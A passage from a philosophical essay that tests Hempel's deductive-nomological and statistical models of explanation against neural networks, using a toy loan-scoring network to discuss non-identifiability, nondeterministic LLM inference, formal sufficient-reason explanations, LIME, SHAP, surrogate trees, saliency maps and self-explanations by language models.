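- C5: The bank's system is a network with this layout and these 11 parameters.
- L5: Every network with this layout, parameters w and input x gives the score F(w, x), where F is the calculation set out earlier.

L5 mentions no bank and has unlimited scope. The singular statements are now among the particular conditions, where Hempel's schema allows them. But L5 now looks more like arithmetic than a law of nature.

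Páez also argues that no single lawlike statement could express how a network's inputs relate to its output, because in a non-linear system the effect of changing one input depends on the others. The loan network is non-linear in this way. At an income of 4, raising the debt from 1 to 2 lowers an applicant's score by 2 points, raising it from 2 to 3 lowers it by 5, and raising it from 4 to 5 lowers it by 3. Yet one short formula entails all these effects. Non-linearity makes a large network's formula hard to interpret, but we can still state it.

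### Which parameters produced the output?

Every premise of a DN explanation must be true, and Páez argues that nobody can establish which parameters a deep network is using, because deep networks are generally not identifiable. In statistics, a model is identifiable if a large enough training set would rule out all but one setting of its parameters.

The loan network isn't identifiable either. Every applicant's score would stay the same if we swapped h1 and h2 along with their weights, or if we doubled the weights going into h1 and halved the weight coming out of it. So nobody could recover the bank's 11 numbers, even from all 1,210 scores.

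Those alternatives don't matter if we only want to deduce scores, because they all compute the same function. Other alternatives do matter, because they fit the bank's records but compute different functions. Suppose nobody in the records had a debt above 2. Then h2 was 0 for all of them, and weights of +3 and −3 on h2 fit the records equally well. But with +3, applicant A would score 4 and get the loan. So we can't tell from the records alone which formula explains A's refusal.

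The bank, however, can read the parameters in the file its software loads, so it doesn't have to infer them from its records. Non-identifiability is an obstacle only to someone who must learn about an unknown model from data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe interpretability researchers as being in the bank's position. They know the weights and architecture from the start, can compute the output for any input, and can alter the network at any point to see what changes. Páez's claim that the true description of a model is "forever inaccessible to human subjects" is false for any model whose parameters people can download.

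A customer of a closed model sees only its outputs, so they can't tell which of the many parameter settings that would produce those outputs is the model's own. The company's engineers could write out a true explanans, and Hempel and Oppenheim require only that the premises be true, not that everyone be able to check them. But a customer given this explanans couldn't distinguish it from a false one that fitted the same outputs.

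An auditor with access to the parameters might settle the matter by rerunning the customer's request and comparing the results. This works only if the same request gives the same output each time. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that with today's standard serving software it often doesn't.

### When the same input gives different outputs

If the same input can lead to different outputs, no deterministic law can connect input to output. Páez raises this objection to DN explanations of networks, although later in the chapter he says that a trained model does not behave stochastically. Some of the variation comes from training, since two rounds of training on the same features can produce models that disagree, but this does not rule out a law about a single trained model. A chatbot, however, can give the same person different answers to the same question without being retrained.

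Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish a language model from the system that contains it. The model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token, and the system then picks a token, often by a random draw. Suppose the model gives "Queens" a probability of 0.7 and "New" a probability of 0.3. The system might generate a random number between 0 and 1, then pick "Queens" if the number is below 0.7 and "New" otherwise.

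The random numbers used to choose tokens usually come from a formula that starts from a stored value, the seed, so they only appear random. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, therefore treat the choice of token as a deterministic function of the model's scores and the sampler's state. Anyone who adds that state to the particular conditions can deduce the token. Without it, the premises give only a probability, and the explanation has to be statistical.

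Users can also switch off the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, so that the system always picks the most probable token. Even then, its answers to the same prompt can differ. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which a large Qwen model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

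The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can affect the total. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits and adds four 4s to 1,000 one at a time, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000 at each step and ends with 1,000. If it adds the 4s together first, it gets 16, and then rounds 1,016 to 1,020. If the total is one token's score, another token with a score of 1,010 would rank above it in the first calculation and below it in the second.

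Thinking Machines Lab traced the differences between answers to the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, and it affects how the software groups its additions. Many engineers had blamed the timing of parallel processors, on the theory that whichever finished first would add its number first, but repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gave exactly the same bits every time. When the team substituted routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

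Later work supports this diagnosis. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the cause as "not stochastic, but numerical", because differences in the last bit change the choice when the two best tokens have nearly equal scores. Xin and colleagues found that changing only the load on a server changed its answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy varied across 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, even at temperature zero. The variation nearly disappeared when the computers stored numbers to higher precision.

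So the outputs differ because the conditions differ, and the usual description of "the same input" leaves some of those conditions out. Xin and colleagues write the output of a language-model server as

y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

where x is the prompt, s is the seed, M is the model's code and weights, D is the deployment (the software version, type of chip and so on), T is a set of values that the operator fixes in advance, and B is the state of the batch. For the purposes of a DN explanation, this is a list of the particular conditions that the deduction needs. A system is batch-invariant if y stays the same whatever B is, in which case the explanation can leave B out.

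Batch-invariant systems exist, but they are new. According to *LLM-42* (January 2026), people were using deterministic inference mostly for debugging and verification. The most widely used serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, now offer modes meant to provide it. When Qin and colleagues tested four configurations of these modes on a Gemma model, all four gave mismatched scores in every kind of test. The team's own engine, which comes with a formal proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. Deterministic modes have also been slow. Xin and colleagues report that existing ones took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as standard software, while their own method, tuned to the load, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) instead gets identical outputs from ordinary routines by keeping the shape of the batch fixed.

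This work answers the objection from determinism, but it also shows that a premise like L3 needs careful wording. If "the result of this calculation" means the exact result, L3 is false of most real systems, because rounding makes their outputs differ from the exact result in the last digits. A true version must either specify the order of the additions or allow a margin for rounding. With a margin, the grade still follows whenever the two highest output numbers are further apart than rounding could move them. The loan network avoids the problem only because computers add small whole numbers exactly.

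Repeatability alone wouldn't make L3 true either. Qin and colleagues note that a deterministic system's outputs can still differ from those the model's specification requires, so it could make the same mistake every time.

### The function, the mathematics and the hardware

The premise that links a network's parameters and input to its output could be a generalisation about that one network, a mathematical statement, or a consequence of physics. These readings differ in what would make the premise false, and therefore in whether the explanation is nomological.

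L1 is a generalisation about one network. The bank's scores conform to it because the bank's software computes them that way, not by accident. L1 is therefore more like a law than the statement about the red apples in the basket. But it can be at most a derivative law, which something more fundamental would have to entail.

L5 is a mathematical statement with the complete generality of a law, but no observation could refute it. If a machine with the bank's parameters gave A a score of 5, we would conclude that the machine was faulty or that someone had misread the parameters, rather than doubt that 2 − 3 − 1 = −2. Hempel regarded mathematical truths as true by virtue of logic and definitions. On that view, L5 is part of the logic used in the deduction, not a premise about the world. The remaining premises state only particular facts, so the argument is sound but isn't a DN explanation, because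 it contains no law.

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, accepts that explanations of models are mathematical. He argues that a machine-learning system, like other software, is an abstract object. Many computers can run the same program, and the program is not identical with any of them. A computer can also run the program wrongly, which presupposes a standard separate from what the computer did. He also argues that people who ask about a model want to know about the function it computes, not the currents in a chip. On this view, nothing inside a model causes anything, strictly speaking, so causal theories of explanation don't apply directly.

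Buijsman proposes counterfactual dependence in place of causes. On his account, we explain an output by showing how it would have differed if the input, the parameters or the training data had been different. Such claims are awkward in pure mathematics, because nothing could have made 2 + 2 equal 5, and some philosophers resort to impossible worlds to make sense of them. Claims about a model's inputs are easier to handle, because we can find out what A would have scored with a debt of 2 by running the program with that debt. The answer holds for the abstract model provided there were "no bugs, no malfunctions", as Buijsman puts it.

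A mathematical account also has to deal with the flagpole problem. Equations have no direction, so one can deduce A's debt from A's income and score. Buijsman observes that some software works backward in this way, calculating the smallest change in the input that would produce a desired output. He takes the direction of explanation from the order of execution: in any run of the program, the debt must be available before the computer can calculate the score. This gives the right answer for applicant A, but the order of steps in a run is causal, so the account takes its direction from the machines it had set aside. Buijsman accepts this and concludes that different mathematical explanations get their direction from different sources.

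Some facts about models have mathematical explanations that do not depend on the order in which steps are executed. Buijsman gives the example of a conflict between measures of fairness. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods a lending model approves 90% of the applicants who would repay and refuses 80% of those who would default. If half the applicants in one neighbourhood would repay, the model approves 55% of applicants there (half of 90% plus half of 20%). If four-fifths would repay in the other, it approves 76%. If r is the share who would repay, the approval rate is 0.2 + 0.7r, so with these figures the two rates are equal only if r is the same in both places. When r differs, the model can equalise them only by approving defaulters as often as repayers, which would make it useless. The algebra explains, without appealing to a law of nature or a cause, why no engineer has managed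 to equalise approval rates for repayers, for defaulters and for applicants overall in neighbourhoods that differ in this way. Philosophers call this explanation by constraint.

Physics is the only candidate that certainly contains laws, so a deduction from the laws of semiconductors and a description of the bank's computer would be nomological. Páez thinks such a deduction is hopeless, because nobody could match the events in the circuits with the operations in the network. He cites Juan Durán's argument that each run of an algorithm involves different physical elements. Erasmus and colleagues don't attempt the deduction either. They discuss the hardware in connection with mechanisms, and propose to take it for granted until there is some sign that classifications depend on it. The batch effects are such a sign, at least for language models. But explaining those effects requires knowing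 the order of the additions, which is still a much higher level of description than that of electrons.

Páez overstates the difficulty of matching circuits with operations, since chip designers lay out circuits precisely so that they carry out specified operations. Qin and colleagues went some way towards checking the connection for their engine. They proved that the routines they send to the chip perform the same operations in the same order for a given request, whatever else the server is doing, though they had to trust the compiler that translates those routines for the chip. Beyond that, one has to assume that the chip does what its designers intended. That assumption is empirical and could turn out to be false, as one would expect of a law. It suggests a better general premise than L1 or L5:

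- L6: Every machine of this design that holds parameters w and receives input x, within stated limits of temperature and voltage, outputs F(w, x), with the additions in this order.

L6 refers to no particular machine, supports counterfactuals and has empirical content. Physical laws presumably entail it, although nobody has written out the derivation. Its limits on temperature and voltage are essential. If L6 required only that the machine be "working properly", and "properly" meant "as the specification requires", it would be true by definition, and the explanation would again be mathematical rather than empirical. L6 concerns an artefact, but this does not disqualify it as a law, since Hempel and Oppenheim's opening example was a thermometer. L6 therefore seems the best case for calling the explanation of an output nomological. In that explanation, the parameters are among the particular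 conditions, so the trained network itself is not the law.

### Accepting or rejecting the law

If L6 or something like it is a law, every output of every network with readable parameters has a DN explanation, and all these explanations are constructed in the same way. These outputs include the classifier's mistakes. When the classifier grades a fatty breast as dense, that grade follows from the same 11 million parameters and general premises as a correct grade does. The explanations of two different grades differ only in their lists of pixels.

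This is why Erasmus and colleagues deny that greater accuracy makes a model less explainable. But "explainable" then no longer distinguishes the models that worry people from those that don't, since a printout of the parameters and the input would satisfy any request for an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also assume complete knowledge of the parameters, yet they describe an understanding of networks as elusive. They want explanations that trace, step by step, how a network's internal mechanisms turn input into output, and they contrast these with explanations that appeal to general laws.

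If there is no such law, complexity still makes no difference, because Páez's objection about generality applies to 11 parameters as much as to a trillion. Anyone who accepts the objection has to say that A's score has no DN explanation, even though a schoolchild could check the calculation, and has to say the same about a pocket calculator's answers. They could still accept the calculation as a mathematical explanation of the kind Buijsman describes.

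Opacity affects only who can complete the deduction. Someone using a closed language model on a busy server doesn't know the parameters or the state of the batch, so they can't deduce the answer they received, whether or not the missing general premise would count as a law.

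## Deductions and approximations computed from a model

A complete deduction of a network's output has a very long explanans, because it includes every parameter and every input value, many of which may have made no difference. Computer scientists have written programs that find a part of the input and prove that this part guarantees the output. These proofs take a lot of computing, so the most popular explanation tools approximate the model instead. Hempel required the premises of an explanation to be true, but an approximation usually describes the model somewhat inaccurately.

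### Sufficient reasons

In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) asked which features of an input make all its other features irrelevant to the decision. One of their examples is a classifier that decides university admissions from four yes-or-no features: whether applicants have work experience, are applying for the first time, passed the entrance exam and have good enough grades. It rejects a first-time applicant with work experience who failed the exam and has poor grades. The failed exam and poor grades together guarantee rejection, because the classifier rejects everyone who has both, whatever their other two features.

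Shih and colleagues called such a set of features a prime-implicant explanation, after a term from logic. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, called it an abductive explanation, and others call it a sufficient reason. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) treats the three terms as synonyms.

In symbols, let f be the classifier, x the input and R the range, meaning the set of inputs that count as possible. A set S of features is sufficient for the output f(x) if

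for every z in R: if zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(z) = f(x)

A set of features S is a sufficient reason if it is sufficient and removing any feature makes it insufficient. Without this minimality requirement, the complete input would always qualify.

One decision can have several sufficient reasons. The admissions classifier accepts an applicant who has all four features in their favour, and Shih and colleagues find three sufficient reasons for this: work experience and good grades; work experience, a first application and a passed exam; and a first application, a passed exam and good grades. Although the first set is smaller, the other two are also minimal, because removing any feature from either would make it insufficient.

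*Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (2026) requires an explanation to satisfy E ∪ D ⊨ P, where ⊨ means "entails". E is the set of input values that the explanation keeps, D contains the network's equations and the permitted range of each input, and P states the prediction. This closely matches Hempel's model, with E as the particular conditions, the equations in place of laws, and P as the explanandum.

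### The deletion algorithm

Shih and colleagues computed their explanations by first converting the classifier into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that can grow exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev and colleagues avoided the conversion. They wrote the network as a set of equations and passed these to a solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of constraints or proves that there are none. Their algorithm for finding a sufficient reason is short:

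1. Fix every feature at its actual value.
2. Free one feature, so that it may take any value in the range, and ask the solver whether the output can now change.
3. If the output can change, fix the feature again. If it can't, leave the feature free for good.
4. Go on until every feature has had its turn. The features that are still fixed form a sufficient reason.

The function max(0, …) isn't linear, so it has to be expressed with extra variables. For the node h1 in the loan network, we write income − debt = y1 − s1, where y1 and s1 are never negative and at least one of them is 0. Then y1 equals max(0, income − debt). The other equations are debt − 2 = y2 − s2, with the same requirements on y2 and s2, and score = 2 × y1 − 3 × y2 − 1. To find out whether A's refusal could turn into an approval, the program also requires the score to be above 0.

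Here is the algorithm at work on applicant A, who has an income of 4, a debt of 3 and a postcode digit of 7:

- Free the postcode. With an income of 4 and a debt of 3 the score is −2 whatever the digit is, so the solver finds no solution and the postcode stays free.
- Free the income as well. The solver finds a solution, such as an income of 6, which gives a score of 2. The program fixes the income at 4 again.
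- Free the debt. With an income of 4 and a debt of 2 the score is 3, so the program fixes the debt at 3 again.

The income of 4 and the debt of 3 remain, so the algorithm automatically removes irrelevant premises, the kind of premise that had to be removed in the hexed salt example. The algorithm has no bearing on whether the general premise, that the bank refuses every application with this income and debt, is a law. That premise follows from the network's formula and the bank's cut-off and is no more lawlike than they are.

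The program has to free features one at a time. For example, an applicant with an income of 0 and a debt of 6 would be refused for either one alone. The program can safely free either feature while the other stays fixed, but if it freed both at once, some of the resulting applicants would get the loan. It therefore reports whichever of the two it tests later, because by then it has already freed the other.

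On images, the order in which pixels are tested can determine whether the explanation makes sense to a person. Ignatiev and colleagues trained small networks to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, such as 1 and 3. When their program tested the pixels from the top left corner to the bottom right, it dropped the upper part of the image from the explanation and kept the lower part. They called this logically correct but admitted that it gave no reasonable hint of why the network chose that digit. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre produced a second sufficient reason and starting with the dark pixels produced a third, and Hempel's conditions give no basis for choosing among the three.

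A sufficient reason is also specific to one model. Shih and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the party of US Congress members from 16 votes. For one Republican, the classification had 30 sufficient reasons, the shortest containing nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same data and obtained a different sufficient reason from each, containing three to five votes. They suggested that the networks might generalise better, but the networks may also have used little of the voting record. Either way, the votes explain only how a model classified the man, not his politics.

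In most of this work, the explanandum is the predicted class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers only the class, so the model's confidence may vary while the class stays the same. To explain why applicant A's score was −2, and not just why it led to a refusal, the program has to check whether the score can change at all.

### The range of inputs

Suppose the bank accepts applications only from people with incomes between 0 and 5. The program frees the postcode as before. When it frees the income, the highest possible score with a debt of 3 is now 2 × 2 − 3 × 1 − 1 = 0, which is still a refusal. So income stays free, and the debt of 3 alone is a sufficient reason, even though neither A nor the network has changed.

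A's income still matters to this explanation. It is no longer a listed condition, but the argument now assumes a range of incomes, with the premise that no applicant has an income above 5. If the bank turns away people with higher incomes, the premise is true of its applicants. But if someone chose the range to make the computation easier, "A's debt of 3 was enough" misleads A, who would have got the loan with an income of 6. A sufficient reason should therefore always be stated with its range.

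This matters a great deal for neural networks, because researchers commonly restrict the range to inputs very close to the actual one. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) let each free pixel vary only within a small distance ε to make the problem more feasible. If income and debt may each vary by at most 1, a debt of 3 is again enough to guarantee A's refusal. For an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 9, the sufficient reason is empty, because the bank refuses everybody within that distance. The program would then report that no feature mattered, although a debt of 9 is about the best reason this bank could have for refusal.

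### What the proofs cost

Each call to the solver must decide whether any permitted change alters the network's output. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the network. The deletion algorithm calls the solver once per feature. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives the same count, linear in the number of features, for any model that can be written as a set of constraints.

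Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder still, because the program has to search through sets of features as well as through inputs. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, describe the problem as Σ₂ᴾ-hard for general networks, which on standard assumptions means an exponential number of solver calls in the worst case. They start from an exception, the neural additive model, which processes each feature separately and adds up the results. For this model, a linear number of calls is enough to find the smallest set. They prove that the problem becomes Σ₂ᴾ-hard again once the parts of the network may combine even a small, fixed number of features. The loan network combines features too, since h1 subtracts debt from income.

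According to *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), exact methods run in polynomial time on decision trees, which classify an input by a series of simple questions, but the problem remains NP-hard for large collections of trees.

Running times have fallen since 2018, but the networks remain small. Ignatiev and colleagues needed a fraction of a second per explanation for most networks with 9 to 32 inputs. For networks with a single middle layer of 15 or 20 nodes and 784-pixel images of digits as input, each explanation took about 53 seconds on a laptop. The average explanation kept 64% of the pixels, and the program never found a smallest possible explanation within an hour.

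Bassan and colleagues sped up the search by testing sets of pixels on a shrunken copy of the network. Their program merges nodes that behave alike and calculates how large an error the merging could cause. Any set that is sufficient for the copy, with this error allowed for, is provably sufficient for the original. When a test fails on the copy, the program runs the image that caused the failure through the original network. If the original doesn't change its answer, the failure came from the merging, and the program splits some nodes again and repeats the test. This cut the average time from 208 to 122 seconds for handwritten digits, from 1,838 to 1,181 seconds for small photographs, and from six and a half hours to just under three for traffic signs.

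The largest network with a published result of this kind seems to be the one that Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) used in *FAME*. It has five convolutional layers, two further layers and, judging by the layer sizes, a little over 100,000 parameters. Exact methods ran out of time or memory on it. FAME instead uses an approximation. It computes linear upper and lower bounds on the network's outputs, and frees a pixel only when the bounds guarantee that the prediction will hold. The bounds are sometimes too loose to certify an irrelevant pixel, so FAME's sets are sufficient but may not be minimal. The main search took about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor and freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average, leaving more than half of the image as the explanation.

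A set that isn't minimal can still be smaller than one that is. On one traffic-sign network, FAME's sets contained 322 features on average and took about 7 seconds to compute, while an exact program's minimal sets contained 338 and took 185 seconds. The exact program removed every feature it could in the order it tested them, but a different order could have left a smaller set.

The breast-density classifier has about a hundred times as many parameters as FAME's largest network. Even if someone computed a sufficient reason for one of its grades, the result might disappoint a radiologist. In FAME's test on photographs, each colour value could vary by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255. The resulting general premise is, roughly, that the network gives the same answer for every image that matches the original on certain pixels and is nearly identical to it elsewhere. This premise is true and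 entails the prediction, but it covers little more than near-copies of one image. Changes that small never make a fatty breast look like a dense one, so the explanation leaves out what makes dense images different.

Reasons stated in terms of pixels are also hard to understand. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) instead looks for the smallest sets of human-level concepts that a network needs to classify a whole group of images correctly. Such a reason is easier to understand, but it needs an additional true premise that links each concept to the numbers in the network.

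### LIME, SHAP and surrogate trees

Most approximations come from a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to the outputs of the black box. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a surrogate near a single input. As Shih and colleagues describe it, LIME generates new inputs close to that input, runs the black box on them and learns a simple model from the results, typically a weighted sum.

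Suppose we take the nine applicants whose income and debt are each within 1 of applicant A's, and weight them equally. (LIME itself gives closer inputs more weight.) The weighted sum that fits their scores best is

score ≈ 1.67 × income − 4.67 × debt + 5.56

For A this gives −1.78, whereas the network gives −2. The formula gets all nine decisions right, but each score is slightly off. Further away, it also gets decisions wrong. For an applicant with no income and no debt, the formula gives 5.56, but the network gives −1 and the bank refuses.

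The formula is therefore false as a statement about the network's scores. It entails A's refusal but not A's score, and the narrower claim that it gives the right decision for those nine applicants is true. LIME's users can seldom establish such a claim, because LIME only samples the neighbourhood and can't rule out an exception among the inputs it didn't sample.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, divides an output among the features using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. It starts from a reference input, changes the features one by one to their values in the actual input, and records how much the output changes at each step. Since the result can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all orders. In practice it also averages over many reference inputs and estimates the averages by sampling.

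Whether A's income counts for or against A depends on the reference applicant. One reference applicant has an income of 6 and a debt of 1, and scores 9. If we change the income to A's first and then the debt, the score goes from 9 to 5 to −2. If we change the debt first, it goes from 9 to 2 to −2. In both orders, income accounts for −4 and debt for −7. Another reference applicant has an income of 2 and no debt, and scores 3. Changing the income to A's raises this score by 4 or 2, depending on the order, so income's share is the average, +3, and debt's share is −8.

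Both results are correct, at least when the program computes the averages exactly. SHAP's values also entail the score, because the reference score and the shares add up to it (9 − 4 − 7 = −2). The problem is that the shares were calculated using A's score of −2, so deducing the score from them is circular. The deduction also needs no general premise about the network.

Sufficient reasons can be used to check such methods. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) defines a feature as relevant if at least one sufficient reason contains it. For applicant A, income and debt are relevant and the postcode isn't. SHAP correctly gives the postcode a share of zero, but if the reference applicant also has an income of 4, it gives A's income a share of zero too. A reader who took zero to mean "irrelevant" would then be wrong about income, even though the share was computed correctly.

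A surrogate can also approximate a model across all its inputs. Suppose an analyst summarizes the loan network with a small decision tree that refuses anyone with a debt of 3 or more and otherwise approves anyone with an income of 3 or more. This tree agrees with the network on 1,100 of the 1,210 possible applicants, or 91%. It also gives the right answer for applicant A, along with a simple deduction. All applicants with a debt of 3 or more get refused, A has a debt of 3, and so A got refused.

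The general premise is false, because the bank lends to people with a debt of 3 if their income is at least 6. The tree therefore offers only what Hempel calls a potential explanation. It misleads A into thinking that the debt was decisive and that the income made no difference. A high rate of agreement over all applicants does not guarantee that the tree gives the right reason in any single case.

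### How often approximations fail

Bassan and colleagues tested how often two fast methods, Anchors and SIS ("sufficient input subsets"), report feature sets that are sufficient for a prediction. Both methods aim for sufficiency but rely on sampling instead of proof. For 100 images from each of three collections, the team checked whether the reported pixels guaranteed the prediction while the others varied within ε. Anchors' sets were sufficient for 25% of the handwritten digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the photographs, compared with 22%, 6% and 0% for SIS. The team's own method reached 100% by construction but took between two minutes and three hours per image, while Anchors took about a second or less.

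The experiment tests Anchors against a stricter standard than the method claims to meet. Shih and colleagues describe an anchor as a set of features that makes the same classification highly likely when the rest vary at random. A single exception among billions of possible images means the features aren't sufficient, but it hardly changes the probability. The experiment therefore shows that three-quarters or more of the anchors can't supply the universal premise of a DN explanation, not that they were false. It also shows that anyone who reads "these pixels were enough" as a guarantee will usually be wrong. An anchor whose probability is right might still serve in a statistical explanation. The results don't establish how LIME and SHAP would perform, since they produce feature weights rather than sets of features.

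### Must a simpler explanation be false?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that explanations of black boxes "cannot have perfect fidelity with respect to the original model". If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would be equal to the model, and we would no longer need the original. Páez quotes this argument against anyone who wants both surrogates and Hempel's truth condition. Stefan Buijsman suggests that a surrogate tree could serve as an explanatory schema, into which one plugs the values of a particular case. Páez replies that this gives up truth from the start, since surrogates are always false.

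Rudin's argument works for explanations meant to reproduce the whole function. A tree with ten questions could match every decision of the loan network by checking first the debt and then whether the income reaches the threshold for that debt. The bank could then use the tree instead of the network, as she says. But an explanation of one output needn't reproduce the function. "The network refuses every application with an income of 4 and a debt of 3" is much simpler than the network and is entirely true. It doesn't cover the other applicants, but leaving them out doesn't make it false.

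Another reply accepts that surrogates are false but denies that this disqualifies them, because scientists routinely explain with idealisations. The ideal gas law helps to explain why a heated balloon swells, even though it treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, which is false of every gas. Hempel's own account of the soap bubbles relied on the gas laws. Páez himself takes up this reply. Following the philosophers Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik, he proposes that a surrogate need only be "true enough" of its target.

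A supporter of Hempel can accommodate idealisations and still require true premises by stating the margin of error. "The air in the tumbler obeys the gas law to within 1%" is true, and it still entails that the bubbles grow. The LIME-style formula can be treated the same way. For each of the nine applicants near A, it gives a score within 1.2 of the network's. It gives A a score of −1.78, so the network's score must be below 0, which entails a refusal. This deduction is sound, but it does not establish the network's exact score.

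FAME simplifies the original network with linear bounds, and the program of Bassan and colleagues shrinks it by merging nodes. Both also calculate how much the simplification can differ from the original, so their conclusions hold for the original. Without this calculation, that would not be guaranteed. Boumazouza and colleagues note that some researchers have computed sufficient reasons on a surrogate, and that these need not hold for the model itself.

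Physicists can usually say what an idealisation leaves out and why the omission does little harm. For example, they can ignore the size of molecules at low pressure because the molecules are so far apart that their size hardly matters. The small tree for the loan network can't be justified this way in A's case, because it leaves out income, which made a difference. For an applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 9, income made no difference, so the same tree gives a good reason. A surrogate can therefore be true enough for one applicant and not for another, and we have to check the original model to find out which.

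### Saliency maps

For images, many tools produce a saliency map, which highlights the regions that mattered most to the prediction. Holmberg (2022), in *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, used the DN account to set out what to expect of such tools. He tested five methods, including one based on SHAP, on a 50-layer network trained to recognise a thousand kinds of object. Ten participants, eight of them students, saw pictures of animals and headgear with the network's predictions, chose the maps they found most useful and explained why.

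In the animal study, participants chose two versions of GradCAM most often, with 38% and 35% of the choices, and Integrated Gradients least often, with 7%. The maps helped participants understand some of the network's mistakes. When it mistook a Komodo dragon for a snake, the maps drew attention to the shape of the tail. When it labelled a horse a Great Dane, two participants used the maps to work out that the network had no category for horses. Holmberg concluded that the methods supply vague evidence, which people have to interpret with their own knowledge of animals and hats.

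With so few participants, the percentages indicate little beyond these people's preferences, and a map may look sensible without being true of the network. The comparison with Hempel is more instructive, because a DN explanation consists of statements and a highlighted tail isn't one. Someone has to add a statement that can be true and entail the prediction, such as "the network labels anything with a tail of this shape a snake". A saliency map is therefore at best a guide to an explanation sketch.

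Holmberg also makes the stronger claim that a network cannot produce a scientifically valid explanation, because it learns from examples and doesn't start from a falsifiable theory. This is plausible for explanations of why the animal in the picture is a Komodo dragon, since the network contains no theory of reptiles. But it doesn't follow that nobody can explain why the network answered "snake". That explanation needs true general premises about the network, which can exist even if the network has none about lizards.

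### Reasons that language models give

A user can ask a language model for its reasons. Suppose the bank replaced its loan network with a language model, which refused applicant A and wrote that A's debt was too high for A's income. This sentence has the same form as the bank's letter, so it is at best another explanation sketch. Completing the sketch would require a true general premise about how the model treats debt and income. The model generates the sentence token by token, like any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the sentence describes the computation that led to the refusal.

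One can test such a reason by changing the facts it mentions. If the model still refuses A when the application shows no debt, the debt wasn't needed for the refusal, and the stated reason is in serious doubt. If the answer changes, the debt made a difference in that comparison, but the reason may still be incomplete, since the postcode might also have mattered. A full check would have to vary every part of the application, as the deletion algorithm does, and no solver can handle a network of that size.

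*TRUE* (2026) starts from the view that a language model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes out, is often a rationalisation after the fact and not a faithful record. It instead requires the model to state its reasoning as a series of operations, without the intermediate numbers or the final answer. A separate system then receives only these steps, not the original problem. If it reaches the correct answer, the explanation counts as trustworthy.

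This tests whether the steps solve the problem, not whether the model followed them. Suppose a model has memorised that 17 × 24 is 408 but describes long multiplication when asked to explain its answer. The explanation passes because the steps lead to 408, even though it is false as an account of what the model did. If a model instead makes a mistake in carrying a digit and accurately describes its faulty procedure, the explanation fails because the steps lead to a wrong answer. Hempel's truth condition would reject the first explanation and accept the second.

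*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) comes closer to testing whether explanations are true, because it compares a model's explanations with evidence from inside the target model, the one being explained. The researchers use a separate procedure to answer questions about the target model's internal states, then train an explainer, also a language model, to give the same answers. One type of question concerns what a direction in the target model's internal numbers responds to. The procedure runs the target model on many texts, notes where that direction is active and picks the description that fits best. If it is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", the description might be "city names".

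The explainer's statement thus has a target that doesn't depend on how convincing the statement sounds. But another language model judges which description fits best, so the target may be wrong. If the direction also responds to the names of airports, "city names" is a false generalisation about it, and an explainer that has learned to match its targets perfectly will repeat the error.

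## Statistical explanation and general laws about neural networks

The breast-density classifier's parameters can explain why it graded one mammogram as dense. They less easily explain why it agreed with radiologists on 87% of the test images when choosing only between dense and non-dense. That figure is a statistic about many images, including many on which the classifier and the radiologists disagreed. Hempel had a second account for explanations that rest on statistics, and Erasmus and colleagues use it to explain a model's accuracy.

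### The inductive-statistical account

Suppose John Jones has a streptococcal infection, takes penicillin and recovers. Nobody can deduce the recovery from the treatment, because penicillin cures most such infections but not all. Hempel held that the treatment can still explain the recovery, with the help of a statistical law. Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, wrote such explanations in this form:

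- p(G, F) = r
- i is F
- Therefore, with support r: i is G

The first line is the law, which gives the probability r that a case of kind F is also of kind G. Here F is the class of streptococcal infections treated with penicillin, G is recovery and i is Jones's illness. The premises don't entail that Jones recovers, but they make it very likely, so Hempel called this an inductive-statistical (IS) explanation.

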